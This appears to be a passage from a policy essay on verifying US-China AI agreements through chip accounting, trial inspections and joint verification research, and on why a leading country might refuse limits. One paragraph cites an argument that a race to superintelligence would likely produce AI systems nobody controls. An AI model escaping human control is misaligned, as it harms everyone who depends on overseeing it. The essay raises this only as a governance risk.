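Some of this work doesn't need a treaty. The easiest step is to agree on a shared unit. American and Chinese engineers could agree on how to convert an Ascend 910C or a B200 into H100-equivalents without disclosing how many of either chip their countries own.

Countries could then make voluntary disclosures. The staged plan in the MIRI draft begins with limited declarations about chips and a joint statement by the two heads of state, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. A country that published only the chip totals at its commercial data centers would reveal little that satellites and company accounts don't already show.

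Trial inspections would be more informative. Each country could open one commercial data center to the other's inspectors, and the host could secretly remove a few dozen chips beforehand. Repeating the exercise would replace assumed error rates with measurements of how often inspectors notice missing chips and how many errors honest records contain. No penalties would apply, so a false alarm would cause only embarrassment.

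American and Soviet teams built and tested nuclear verification equipment together during the Cold War, and *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that rivals do the same for AI, or develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades testing ideas later used in the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI moves too fast for that schedule, so Daley wants short cycles that begin with national or unofficial exercises.

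The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks both countries would gain from sharing AI tests and safeguards, and notes that America's lead in developing them may not last. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that such cooperation also has risks. Research on counting chips seems to be one of the safer areas for cooperation, because seals and sampling plans don't help anyone train a better model.

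### A party that expects to win

None of these steps gives a country a reason to join if it expects to win the AI race. Daley acknowledges that if a large enough lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the country behind would welcome monitoring, but the leader would give away its advantage by accepting it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more general point that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

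Skeptics in Washington suspect China of the opposite calculation. Another National Institute for Public Policy paper argues that Beijing gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. The paper also calls it a category error to apply count-and-cap verification to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. Chip accounts partly meet that objection, since inspectors can count chips, but they don't make a cap attractive to the country that has more chips.

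In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring were perfect and exposed no other secrets, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of arming. This result may not apply to AI, because the model treats arming only as an expense. Unlike missiles, AI data centers bring in revenue and may help cure diseases, so a country that stops building them gives up income as well as power. The joint gain from a deal could therefore be small or even negative.

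The strongest reply is that the leader may be wrong about what it would win. Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would probably end with AI systems that nobody controls, so arriving first would be no advantage. A government that believed this would have as much reason to join an agreement when leading as when trailing. A government that put that risk at 1 percent and its chance of lasting dominance at 50 percent probably would not join while leading, and better accounts would not change its mind.

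Opinions in government can change faster than verification technology. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership transitions and social unrest can create opportunities for arms control because they make adversaries less certain about each other. A new leader who doubted that the AI race could be won could propose limits within months, but inspectors would need years to build reliable accounts from nothing.
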